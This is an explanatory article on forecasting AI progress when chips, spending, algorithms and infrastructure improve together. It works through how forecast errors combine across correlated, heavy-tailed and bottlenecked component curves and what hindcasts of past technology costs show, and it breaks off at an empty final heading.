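# Forecasting AI progress when hardware, algorithms and infrastructure all improve at once

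## The separate curves behind AI progress

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how capable AI systems will be at a later date, or when they will reach some milestone. Most quantitative forecasts start by measuring how fast something has improved and extending the trend. This is simplest when a technology has one measure of quality and one main source of improvement, and AI has neither. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models get better chips each year, and they also spend more on them, find better training methods, collect better data and build larger data centres.

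Someone who buys AI chips purely for performance per dollar can follow a single trend. Nvidia's GB300, a recent chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, and it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the improvement per dollar at about 37 times. The progress from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to its later model o3 is harder to capture with one measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that the two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecast based on the loss alone would have missed this improvement, much of which came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that follows pretraining.

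A component curve is the improvement over time of one input, such as chip performance per dollar. A composite technology, such as a frontier model, is one whose performance depends on several component curves. Whether composite technologies are harder to forecast than simple ones depends on how uncertain each curve is and whether forecasts of the curves tend to be wrong in the same direction. Each extra curve adds a source of error, but slower progress than expected in chips may coincide with faster progress than expected in algorithms, so that the errors partly cancel.

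### The inputs and how fast they are growing

The most familiar input is chip price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys. Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, divided it by the money spent on them, and found growth of about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate uses the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet, so gains on real workloads may differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar long-run rate of about 1.5× a year over six decades.

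Spending has grown faster, with the cost of training a frontier model rising 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Genewein and colleagues use 2.5× a year for a different quantity, investment in computing hardware over the past decade, but the gap gives some idea of the range. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in the computing used to train frontier language models, which has been about 5× a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval: 4× to 6×). Some of the extra money pays for longer training runs rather than more hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs have been getting about 1.4× longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training computing. Runs much longer than a year look unlikely, and the trend reaches a year around 2029 (90% interval: 2026 to 2036).

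Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's model with a third of the computing, efficiency has tripled. Estimates of how fast efficiency grows vary widely. Genewein and colleagues use 3× a year and cite work that finds about 6×. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates that run from about 1.1× to 3.2× a year and arrives at 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. The range is wider than the spread of the four estimates because most of them have wide intervals of their own. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help equally at every size of training run, and researchers dispute how much the other improvements depend on scale.

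Prices are easier to observe than efficiency, but several causes affect them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5× to 10× a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of that decline. On one benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the remainder attributed to algorithms is about 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

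The best evidence on data comes from small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data reduced the computing needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, or about 1.5× and 1.2× a year. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also leave open whether synthetic text can continue the trend once developers have used up the internet. Because better data lowers the computing needed for a given score, it already counts as algorithmic efficiency under the definition above, and a forecaster who multiplies in a separate factor for data may count it twice.

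Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Developers then train it further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Since September 2024 they have also released reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and so use more computing on each question. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining. These techniques have no standard unit like dollars or chips, so forecasters have to infer their pace from results. One clue comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single scale. Its frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, while Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning at 6 points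 a year.

All of this needs buildings and electricity. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023. This is slower than the 5× growth in training runs, but developers can make up the difference for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

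### Combining the rates

Forecasters often combine these rates into one quantity called effective compute, which is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. A model with ten times the effective compute of an older one should perform as if its developers had kept the old methods and used ten times the computing.

The factors multiply because each acts on what the others supply. If a developer spends 2.5 times as much on chips, and each dollar buys 1.5 times the performance, the developer has 3.75 times the computing. An algorithm that gets three times as much out of each unit raises the combined gain to 11.25 times. Genewein and colleagues use these numbers and round the result down to 10× a year. Other reasonable choices give different results. Epoch AI's 5× for training computing already includes chips and spending.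 Multiplying it by Tadepalli's 2.5× for algorithms gives 12.5×, and using the higher algorithmic estimate of 6× gives 30×. None of these calculations includes a separate factor for reinforcement learning or reasoning.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, because the logarithm of a product equals the sum of the logarithms:

ln(1.5) + ln(2.5) + ln(3) = 0.405 + 0.916 + 1.099 = 2.420 = ln(11.25)

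On this natural-log scale, yearly growth can be divided among the inputs, with 17% coming from chips, 38% from spending and 45% from algorithms. Steady percentage growth becomes a straight line, whose average yearly rise is the drift. Errors also become symmetrical, so a forecast that is double the true value and one that is half of it both miss by 0.69.

### How trend forecasts miss

Trend extrapolation assumes that the average yearly change over some past period, called the drift, will continue. The chips that companies bought in 2024 averaged 23% better performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and the chips bought in 2025 were 91% better than those bought in 2024. In natural logarithms those changes are 0.21 and 0.65, so the drift is 0.43 and each year's change differs from it by 0.22. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift, though two years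 are far too few to estimate it seriously.

Uncertainty about the drift itself matters more in longer-range forecasts. The confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar runs from 36% to 66% a year. Over five years, the low end multiplies performance per dollar by 4.7 and the high end by 12.6.

Forecast error is the gap between forecast and outcome, measured here as the logarithm of their ratio. Forecasters can collect errors without waiting years by making hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at a past date and are checked against what followed. As a rough example, chip price-performance grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Extending that trend to the end of 2025 would have predicted less than half the actual price-performance, because buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. The error is about 0.76, which is large for an eighteen-month forecast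 of a single curve whose long-run growth rate is about as steady as any in the field.

The shape of the error distribution matters as well as the typical size of the errors. Under a normal distribution, the bell curve, an error more than four standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 16,000 forecasts. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme errors much more often. Under one of these, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error that large occurs about once in 160 forecasts, even though the standard deviation is the same. Ten or twenty past errors are often too few to tell which kind of distribution produced them.

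Large errors also differ in what comes after them. A jump is a one-off change in level far larger than the trend's usual yearly change. A trend break is a lasting change in the trend's slope. Suppose an index has been gaining 10 points a year and then gains 40 in year 3:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
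| Jump in year 3 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 160 | 170 | 180 | 190 |
| Trend break after year 2 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 240 | 280 |

In year 3, the jump and the break look the same in the numbers. By year 6, a forecast that extended the old trend is 30 points too low after the jump and 120 points too low after the break.

OpenAI's pretraining is a current example of this problem. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the AI evaluator METR, shows the company's loss falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed research and larger training runs probably arrived together. If so, much of the acceleration is catch-up, and the loss could go back to falling at its earlier rate.

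### Inputs, indices and dates

A forecaster can predict an input, an index of capability such as ECI, or the date of a milestone. Being good at predicting one does not make someone good at predicting the others. Genewein and colleagues consider the amount of computing easier to forecast than what it will be able to do, because it has grown fairly steadily for a decade or more. They think capability could grow linearly, exponentially or anything in between, even if effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

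Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released a record of the loss of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would therefore have been a poor guide to progress in those years. The reason, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

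The ECI frontier rose in a roughly straight line from September 2024 to early November 2026, while OpenAI's loss barely changed at first and then fell quickly. A forecaster could have predicted the index well by extending that line, without knowing which input was responsible for the rise.

Forecasting a date adds another uncertain step, because the forecaster has to decide what level counts as the milestone. If two forecasters agree that an index rises 14 points a year but place the milestone 28 points apart, their dates differ by two years. At 6 points a year, they would differ by nearly five. The disagreement is far larger for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median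 date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A year earlier, those medians were 2060 and 2164. The second had moved 48 years closer, though no input had advanced by anything like 48 years' worth. Sarma and colleagues find that trends in computing and investment do have predictive value, but too few forecasts of AGI dates have come due for anyone to know how well calibrated they are.

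## How errors combine when several curves are multiplied

A forecaster who multiplies separate forecasts for chips, spending and algorithms also multiplies their errors. On the natural-log scale, the error in the combined forecast is the sum of the errors in the separate forecasts.

### Independent and correlated errors

Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the volatilities of two component curves, and let ρ be the correlation between their yearly changes. Correlation runs from −1 (the curves always deviate from their drifts in opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they deviate in lockstep). Variance is volatility squared, or the average squared deviation from the drift. If the curves deviate by a and b in some year, their sum deviates by a + b, and the square of that is a² + b² + 2ab. Averaging over many years gives

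variance of the sum = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

With more curves, there is one squared term per curve and one cross term per pair of curves. If the curves are independent, the cross terms are zero.

Three invented curves, loosely modelled on chips, spending and algorithms, have drifts of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1 and volatilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The squared terms are 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.26, and the cross terms are 2ρ × (0.03 + 0.04 + 0.12) = 0.38ρ. The total volatility is therefore √(0.26 + 0.38ρ).

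| | Drift | Volatility | Volatility ÷ drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Spending | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Algorithms | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Whole, independent curves | 2.3 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Whole, correlation 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Whole, correlation 1 | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

A drift of 2.3 means roughly tenfold growth a year. If the curves are independent, growth is 6× in a year one volatility below the drift and 17× in a year one volatility above it. If the curves are perfectly correlated, those figures become 4.5× and 22×.

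In every row, the whole is more volatile than any of its parts, but it is less volatile relative to its own growth than the average part, except at a correlation of 1. The first comparison matters for forecasting levels and the second for forecasting dates. Over five years of independent shocks, volatility grows by a factor of √5. The whole then has a typical error of 1.14, or a factor of 3.1, while the chip curve has an error of 0.22, or a factor of 1.25, so the level of the whole is much harder to predict. The date when the whole reaches a given level is easier to predict, because fast growth quickly makes up for a shortfall. Dividing each error by its drift shows that the whole typically reaches its expected five-year level about six months early or late, compared with about nine months for the chip curve.

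These figures treat the drifts as known. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model a technology's log cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's shock permanently changes the level. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is σ²(τ + τ²/m), before a correction for estimating σ as well. The τ term comes from new shocks and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated drift. With five past changes and a five-year forecast, the two terms are equal, and the typical error of the combined forecast rises from 1.14 to 1.61 in natural logs, where 1.61 corresponds to a factor of five. At ten years, the error in the drift contributes twice as much to the squared error as the shocks do. For long forecasts, then, the risk that all the drifts were estimated from an unusually good period is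 a bigger worry than the risk that two inputs will have a bad year together.

Adding more correlated curves reduces volatility relative to drift, but only up to a limit. For the product of n curves with the same drift and volatility, the ratio of volatility to drift is the single-curve ratio multiplied by √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n), where ρ is the correlation between each pair of curves. At a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 0.82 for three curves and 0.74 for ten, and it approaches 0.71 as more are added.

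### What could make AI's inputs move together

Money is the most obvious link between the curves. The same investors pay for chips, researchers, experiments and buildings, so if they lost confidence, several curves would slow at once.

Chips are another link, because developers use them both to train models and to test new training methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this by assuming that algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. Here E is the computing used for experiments, λ is the return on experiments and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, so efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental computing.

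In the invented example, computing grows by 1.2 a year (chips plus spending) and algorithms by 1.1. If computing growth halved to 0.6, a forecaster who treated algorithms as separate would expect total growth of 1.7. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, algorithm growth would also halve, to 0.55, and the total would be 1.15. This result depends heavily on their choice to treat computing as the only input to research, which rules out a scenario in which AI researchers improve algorithms quickly without more chips. In an appendix, they add human labour to the model, which weakens the link between growth in computing and in algorithms unless the supply of labour slows too.

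AI can also improve several inputs directly. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models propose changes to code and an evolutionary procedure keeps the best ones. According to Google Cloud, it found a way to schedule data-centre tasks that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It also sped up code used to train the Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit change for an upcoming version of the company's AI chip, the TPU. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". So one system has been applied to infrastructure, algorithms and chips. But the measured gains are about 0.01 in natural logarithms, far smaller than the volatilities of 0.1 to 0.4. The correlation would become important if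 such gains were ten or twenty times larger.

Some links are negative. A developer that needs a fixed amount of computing for its next model may spend more when chips improve less than expected, and researchers who are short of chips have more reason to find ways to use less computing. In the example, a correlation of −0.25 between every pair would reduce the combined volatility to 0.41.

### Splitting a trend does not change the forecast

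With the simplest method of extrapolation, forecasting each input separately and multiplying the results gives exactly the same answer as extending the trend of their product.

The average yearly change over T years depends only on the first and last points, because everything in between cancels: (y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (y_T − y_{T−1}) = y_T − y₀. The estimated drift of each component is therefore its total rise divided by T. The components' rises add up to the rise of the whole, so their drifts add up to the drift of the whole. If three curves rise by 1.2, 3.6 and 4.4 over four years, their drifts are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1, which add up to 2.3. The whole rises by 9.2, and 9.2 ÷ 4 is also 2.3. Fitting straight lines by least squares gives the same equality, provided every curve uses the same dates.

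The error bars also match if the forecaster includes the correlations between the curves, which the past volatility of the overall trend already reflects. If the true correlation is 0.5, the overall trend's past volatility will be about 0.67, but a forecaster who splits the trend and assumes independence will use 0.51. The split forecast will then have the same centre, but its error bars will be about a quarter too narrow.

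Economists have tested whether splitting improves inflation forecasts by comparing direct forecasts of the overall price index with forecasts of its parts added together. *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (2020) describes earlier work in which using more parts improved the forecast. The suggested explanation is that shocks to some prices last longer than shocks to others, and a forecaster who sees only the total can't tell which kind has just happened. A strong common component favours forecasting the total directly, and it can dominate the total even when it matters little for each part. In *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning* (2023), machine-learning models beat a simple benchmark on every part of the index, yet adding up forecasts of the finest parts was no more accurate than forecasting the total, possibly because a bad forecast for a single part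 can spoil the sum.

Splitting a forecast into components helps when the forecaster knows something about one of them that the past trend doesn't show. For example, there is a practical limit on how long training runs can last. Longer runs have added about 0.34 a year to the logarithm of training compute, and a forecaster can subtract that amount from the projected annual increase once runs stop getting longer.

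Suppose that after two years a limit on spending cuts its annual growth in the invented example from 0.9 to 0.2, in natural-log units. Extending the overall trend for five years gives total growth of 11.5. Changing only the spending curve gives 9.4, which is lower by a factor of eight. If algorithms also slow in proportion to computing, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the total is about 7.5, lower by another factor of seven. A forecaster who gets the limit right but ignores its effect on the other curves removes only about half of the error, measured in logs.

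### Heavy tails and shared shocks

Volatility describes ordinary years but is a poor guide to extreme ones. In many heavy-tailed distributions, the chance of a shock larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α) once x is large, where α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has an exponent of 3, so doubling the size of a large shock makes it about eight times rarer. If the exponent is 2 or below, the variance is infinite and the formulas above no longer apply.

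When several independent shocks of this kind add up to something very large, one of them is almost always responsible. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, show why by writing out the chance that two shocks together exceed a high threshold x:

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = P(X₁ > x) + P(X₂ > x) − P(both exceed x) + P(neither exceeds x, but their sum does)

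For independent heavy-tailed shocks, the last two terms become negligible as x grows, so the chances add. With n similar curves, a very large shock is about n times as likely as with one. Mathematicians call this the principle of the single big jump.

Suppose a composite technology is the product of three curves, each with the same drift, a tail exponent of 3 and a 1% chance each year of a log shock greater than 1, which is a factor of 2.7. The composite then has about a 3% chance of such a shock each year, but it also grows three times as fast as each curve. To be equally large relative to growth, a shock to the composite must exceed 3, which is 27 times rarer for each curve. With three curves, the chance is 3 × 1% ÷ 27, or about 0.11%. In general, combining n curves with tail exponent α multiplies the chance of a shock that is large relative to growth by n × n^(−α), or n^(1−α), which is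 one ninth in this example.

This dilution is far stronger under a normal distribution. An error of four standard deviations in one curve happens about once in 16,000 forecasts. When three independent curves are multiplied, an error equally large relative to their combined growth happens less than once in 200 billion. Heavy-tailed errors are also diluted as more curves are multiplied, but much more slowly.

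The formula reverses when the exponent is below 1. Such shocks have an infinite average, and *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) discusses proofs that spreading a stake over several independent risks of this type can raise the chance of exceeding any given threshold. Tails this heavy would be extraordinary in a technology's yearly log changes. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails of any kind in the errors of past technology forecasts.

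All of this assumes that the shocks are independent. If one shock X hits all n curves equally, the whole moves by nX, and its growth is also n times that of one curve. Relative to growth, the shock is therefore as large and as likely as it would be for a single curve. In absolute terms, though, the whole is n^α times as likely as one curve to exceed a high threshold. In the example, that is 27 times as likely, compared with 3 times for independent shocks.

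Chen, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotic Diversification of Value-at-Risk with Heterogeneous Tails*, study the cases in between for insurance losses. They prove that, within a widely used family of dependence models, the multiplier rises steadily with the strength of the dependence when the exponent is above 1. They also show that only the risks with the heaviest tail matter at the extremes. If algorithms were prone to rare breakthroughs and chips were not, the most extreme surprises in overall progress would come from algorithms.

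Even a small share of common shocks can cause many of the large surprises in the combined curve. Suppose nine in ten of each curve's large shocks affect only that curve, and the tenth hits all three. Relative to total growth, the separate shocks produce large surprises 0.9 × 1/9, or 0.1, times as often as in a single curve. The shared shocks also produce them 0.1 times as often. The shared tenth of each curve's large shocks therefore accounts for half of the combined curve's large relative surprises, and adding more curves would reduce only the other half.

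### When the slowest input sets the pace

Multiplying the curves assumes that a developer can make up for less of one input with more of another. Sometimes this is impossible. For example, a better chip can't make up for having no electricity. In such cases the output depends on the scarcest input, so the forecaster should use a minimum instead of a product.

While one input is the bottleneck, overall progress has the same drift and volatility as that input. Errors in the other inputs have no effect, so they can't offset errors in the bottleneck. If the chip curve from the example were the bottleneck, the ratio of volatility to drift would be 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the product of three independent curves.

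The largest errors come when the limiting input changes. Suppose a developer's supply of chips could support a computing capacity that starts at 0 on the log scale and grows by 0.9 a year, while its electricity could support a capacity that starts at 3 and grows by 0.3 a year. Chips are the bottleneck until year 5, when both inputs support 4.5. Electricity then becomes the bottleneck, which produces a trend break. A forecaster who extends the trend from the first five years predicts 7.2 for year 8, but the actual capacity is 5.4. The forecast is too high by a factor of six, and the error grows by 0.6 on the log scale each year.

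The forecaster could not have predicted the shortage from the first five years of capacity data, because electricity had no effect on capacity until it ran short. The forecaster would have had to measure the spare electricity, and even then the predicted date would be sensitive to measurement error. The gap closes by 0.6 a year in natural logs, so overestimating the spare supply by a factor of 1.8 puts the predicted shortage a year too late.

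When inputs grow steadily, this effect can only slow progress, because the slowest-growing input eventually falls behind the others. A sudden acceleration requires the limiting input to improve. If the developer in the example secured a large new power supply in year 8, worth 3 on the log scale, capacity would jump only from 5.4 to 7.2, because chips would again be the limit. The size of the jump depends on how much unused progress has built up in the other inputs.

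Uncertainty adds a bias around the time when one input replaces the other as the scarcer one. If both have the same central forecast, and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logs, the scarcer one will on average turn out 0.28 below that forecast. A forecaster who takes the smaller of the two central forecasts will therefore be about a third too high.

Research itself may have bottlenecks. In Tadepalli's model of automated AI research, better capabilities let AI take over tasks from people, while better efficiency lets a developer run more automated researchers. If capabilities improve too slowly, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If efficiency doesn't improve, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and Tadepalli argues that a fixed number cannot sustain exponential progress. The tighter of the two constraints eventually lowers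 the growth rate.

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of such weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that in key American sectors, machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. A gap like this makes the tasks left to people more of a constraint each year.

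### A model of linked components

The examples so far take each component curve as given. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) ask where such curves come from and why some are smoother than others. They model a technology as n components whose costs add up to the total cost. A component can be a part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which might be done first by forklift and later by conveyor belt.

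Components affect one another. Changing one also changes the costs of d − 1 others, so each change affects a cluster of d components. Innovation then proceeds by blind trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of components that it affects, including itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum. Otherwise keep the old ones.

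With a single component and new costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the cost after t attempts is the lowest draw so far. If the current cost is c, a new draw is lower with probability c, so improvements become rarer as the cost falls. Each improvement cuts the cost by half on average. The expected fall per attempt is therefore c × c/2, and the cost declines roughly as 1/t.

Larger clusters make success rarer still, because several draws have to come out low together. If one component costs 0.1, one draw in 10 improves on it. If two linked components cost 0.1 between them, only one attempt in 200 does, and for three it is one in 6,000. McNerney and colleagues show that after many attempts the total cost follows a power law:

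cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find cheaper versions of a single component, and γ = 1 when draws are evenly spread. If γd = 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If γd = 3, doubling the attempts reduces the cost to about 80% of its previous level, which is common for real technologies. A tenfold reduction then takes a thousand times as many attempts.

In this model, the number of components does not appear in the exponent. A technology with 30 parts improves more slowly at first than one with 10, but in the long run it improves at the same rate if its parts are equally interconnected. Adding connections between parts therefore slows improvement much more than adding parts alone.

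The power law relates cost to the number of attempts, but forecasters usually care about how cost changes over years. If the number of attempts grows exponentially at a rate of g a year, cost falls exponentially at a rate of g/(γd) a year. Progress like Moore's law could therefore come from rapidly growing effort on a problem that keeps getting harder.

### Long pauses and large drops

In real designs, components differ in how many others they affect. A component can become cheaper when someone changes it or another component that affects it. Its long-run progress depends on the smallest cluster that contains it, since small clusters are the easiest to improve. The component whose smallest cluster is the largest improves most slowly and sets the long-run rate for the whole technology.

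As the other components get cheaper, the slowest-improving one makes up a growing share of the total cost. Attempts to improve it almost always fail, so the total barely falls. When an attempt succeeds, it can cut the total sharply. Progress is then faster for a while because the next-slowest components account for more of the total again, until the slowest one dominates again.

McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components each, 50,000 times per design. In the design where four components were tied as the slowest, total cost fell fairly smoothly, because a lucky or unlucky run in one of them was averaged with the other three. In the design where one component was much slower than the rest, total cost fell in irregular steps in individual simulations. The design with two dominant components fell in between. Independent errors average out over the number of components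 tied for slowest, not the total number, so a technology with a hundred parts and one bad bottleneck can be as erratic as a technology with one part.

Several assumptions limit how far the model applies. It assumes that innovators draw each new design from scratch without learning from past attempts, whereas engineers usually modify what already works. It also keeps the pattern of connections between components fixed, though redesigning that pattern is a common way to make progress. The model adds component costs together, so the component that improves most slowly gradually dominates the total. This doesn't happen when inputs multiply, as they do in effective compute. The model better fits a quantity such as the total time of a training step, where delays in moving data take up a growing share as calculation gets faster.

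### How the model compares with data

The article shows cost histories for coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors that roughly follow power laws, but many other theories would predict the same pattern. McNerney and colleagues checked their formulas mainly against simulations. When the article came out, co-author Jessika Trancik told MIT News that the team was moving on to test the theory on large data sets. Koen Frenken, an economist of innovation who was not involved, called it "a long-awaited theory" of why technologies improve at such different rates.

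The direct test would be to map the connections in many products, calculate each product's predicted rate and compare it with history. Such maps require interviews with engineers, and few are public. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, found only one map for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew, so they used patents instead. They took about 100 highly cited patents from each of 27 technological fields and counted how often six words or word stems appeared that tend to indicate unwanted interactions between parts, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts, while CT scanners and superconductors had the lowest.

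Basnet and Magee predicted that improvement rates, which ranged from 3% to 65% a year, would rise with the inverse of the word count. The correlation was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which accounts for about 31% of the variation, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random selections of 14 fields. They attribute some of the remaining variation to differences in how performance changes with size, which they did not measure, and some to the crudeness of counting words. Fields with many complaints about side effects could also differ from the others in ways unrelated to connections.

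They also give a physical reason to expect computer chips to improve quickly. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts from one another. Isolating parts is harder in high-power machines, because the parts have to match and their side effects, such as heat, grow with the power. By this argument, the circuits on a chip should be easier to improve piece by piece than the power and cooling equipment around it.

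The patent study tested only how fast technologies improve. The evidence that a single bottleneck makes progress erratic, while several equal ones keep it smooth, still comes from the simulations. That claim matters more for forecast errors, and testing it would require a map of each technology's connections and data on how much its yearly progress varies.

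## Forecasts of dozens of past technologies, tested in hindsight

Cost histories are much easier to find than maps of how a technology's parts affect one another, and researchers can use them to test forecasting methods directly by hindcast. Hindcasts also avoid the problems that make forecasts people actually made in the past harder to use. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that most long-range forecasts were too vague to score or came without stated confidence, and that few could be compared with a simple baseline.

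Farmer and Lafond tested thousands of forecasts of technology costs against what later happened. They took most of their data from a Santa Fe Institute database, whose compilers had collected whatever cost histories they could find. After removing near-duplicates, they had 66 technologies, including transistors, beer, aluminium and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical series stop around 1970 because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

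Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes. Using more years would have improved the forecasts but left fewer years to test them on. Farmer and Lafond made a forecast from every possible starting year to every later year in the data. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

These forecasts are far from independent. A ten-year forecast made in 1980 and another made in 1981 share nine years of shocks. Long series also count for much more than short ones, because the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a series' length. American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, while DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology, supplies 28. Farmer and Lafond found that the main results held when they weighted every technology equally or removed half of them at random.

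### Where the error formula comes from

Let y_t be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. The random walk with drift is

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here μ is the drift, which is negative when costs fall, and n_t is that year's shock. The shocks are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the volatility.

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m changes, written μ̂, and predicts a log cost of y_t + μ̂τ in τ years' time. The error is the actual value minus the forecast:

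error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ})

The second part is a sum of τ independent shocks, so its variance is τσ². The first part comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m changes has variance σ²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies this by τ². Adding the two variances gives the formula from the previous section, σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With five past changes, the expression in brackets is 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the volatility, σ, multiplied by the square root of that value, so it grows from 1.1σ at one year to 3.2σ at five and 10σ at twenty.

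### Why short histories produce extreme errors

An error of 0.3 would be enormous for milk but ordinary for memory chips. To pool errors across technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each one by √(τ + τ²/m) and by σ̂, the volatility estimated from the same five changes used to estimate the drift. If they had known the true volatility, the rescaled errors would have followed a normal distribution.

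Five changes give a poor estimate of volatility, however. Sometimes they happen to be similar, and the technology looks steadier than it is. The estimate comes out at less than half the true volatility about 9% of the time, and an ordinary error then looks more than twice as large as it should. Averaging over all the possible estimates turns the normal distribution into Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which is four here. (One degree is lost because the same changes are used to estimate the drift.)

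Even when every underlying shock is normally distributed, estimating the typical size of an error from five past changes makes large errors much more common. An error more than four times the estimated size occurs about once in 62 forecasts, instead of once in 16,000 if the typical size were known. With 30 past changes, it occurs about once in 2,500.

Many AI trends have only a few years of data. A forecaster who judges each new result against the volatility of those years will see many results that look like extreme surprises, perhaps only because the volatility was underestimated. Forecasters have to allow for this before concluding that extreme surprises are becoming more common.

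### How well the errors fitted

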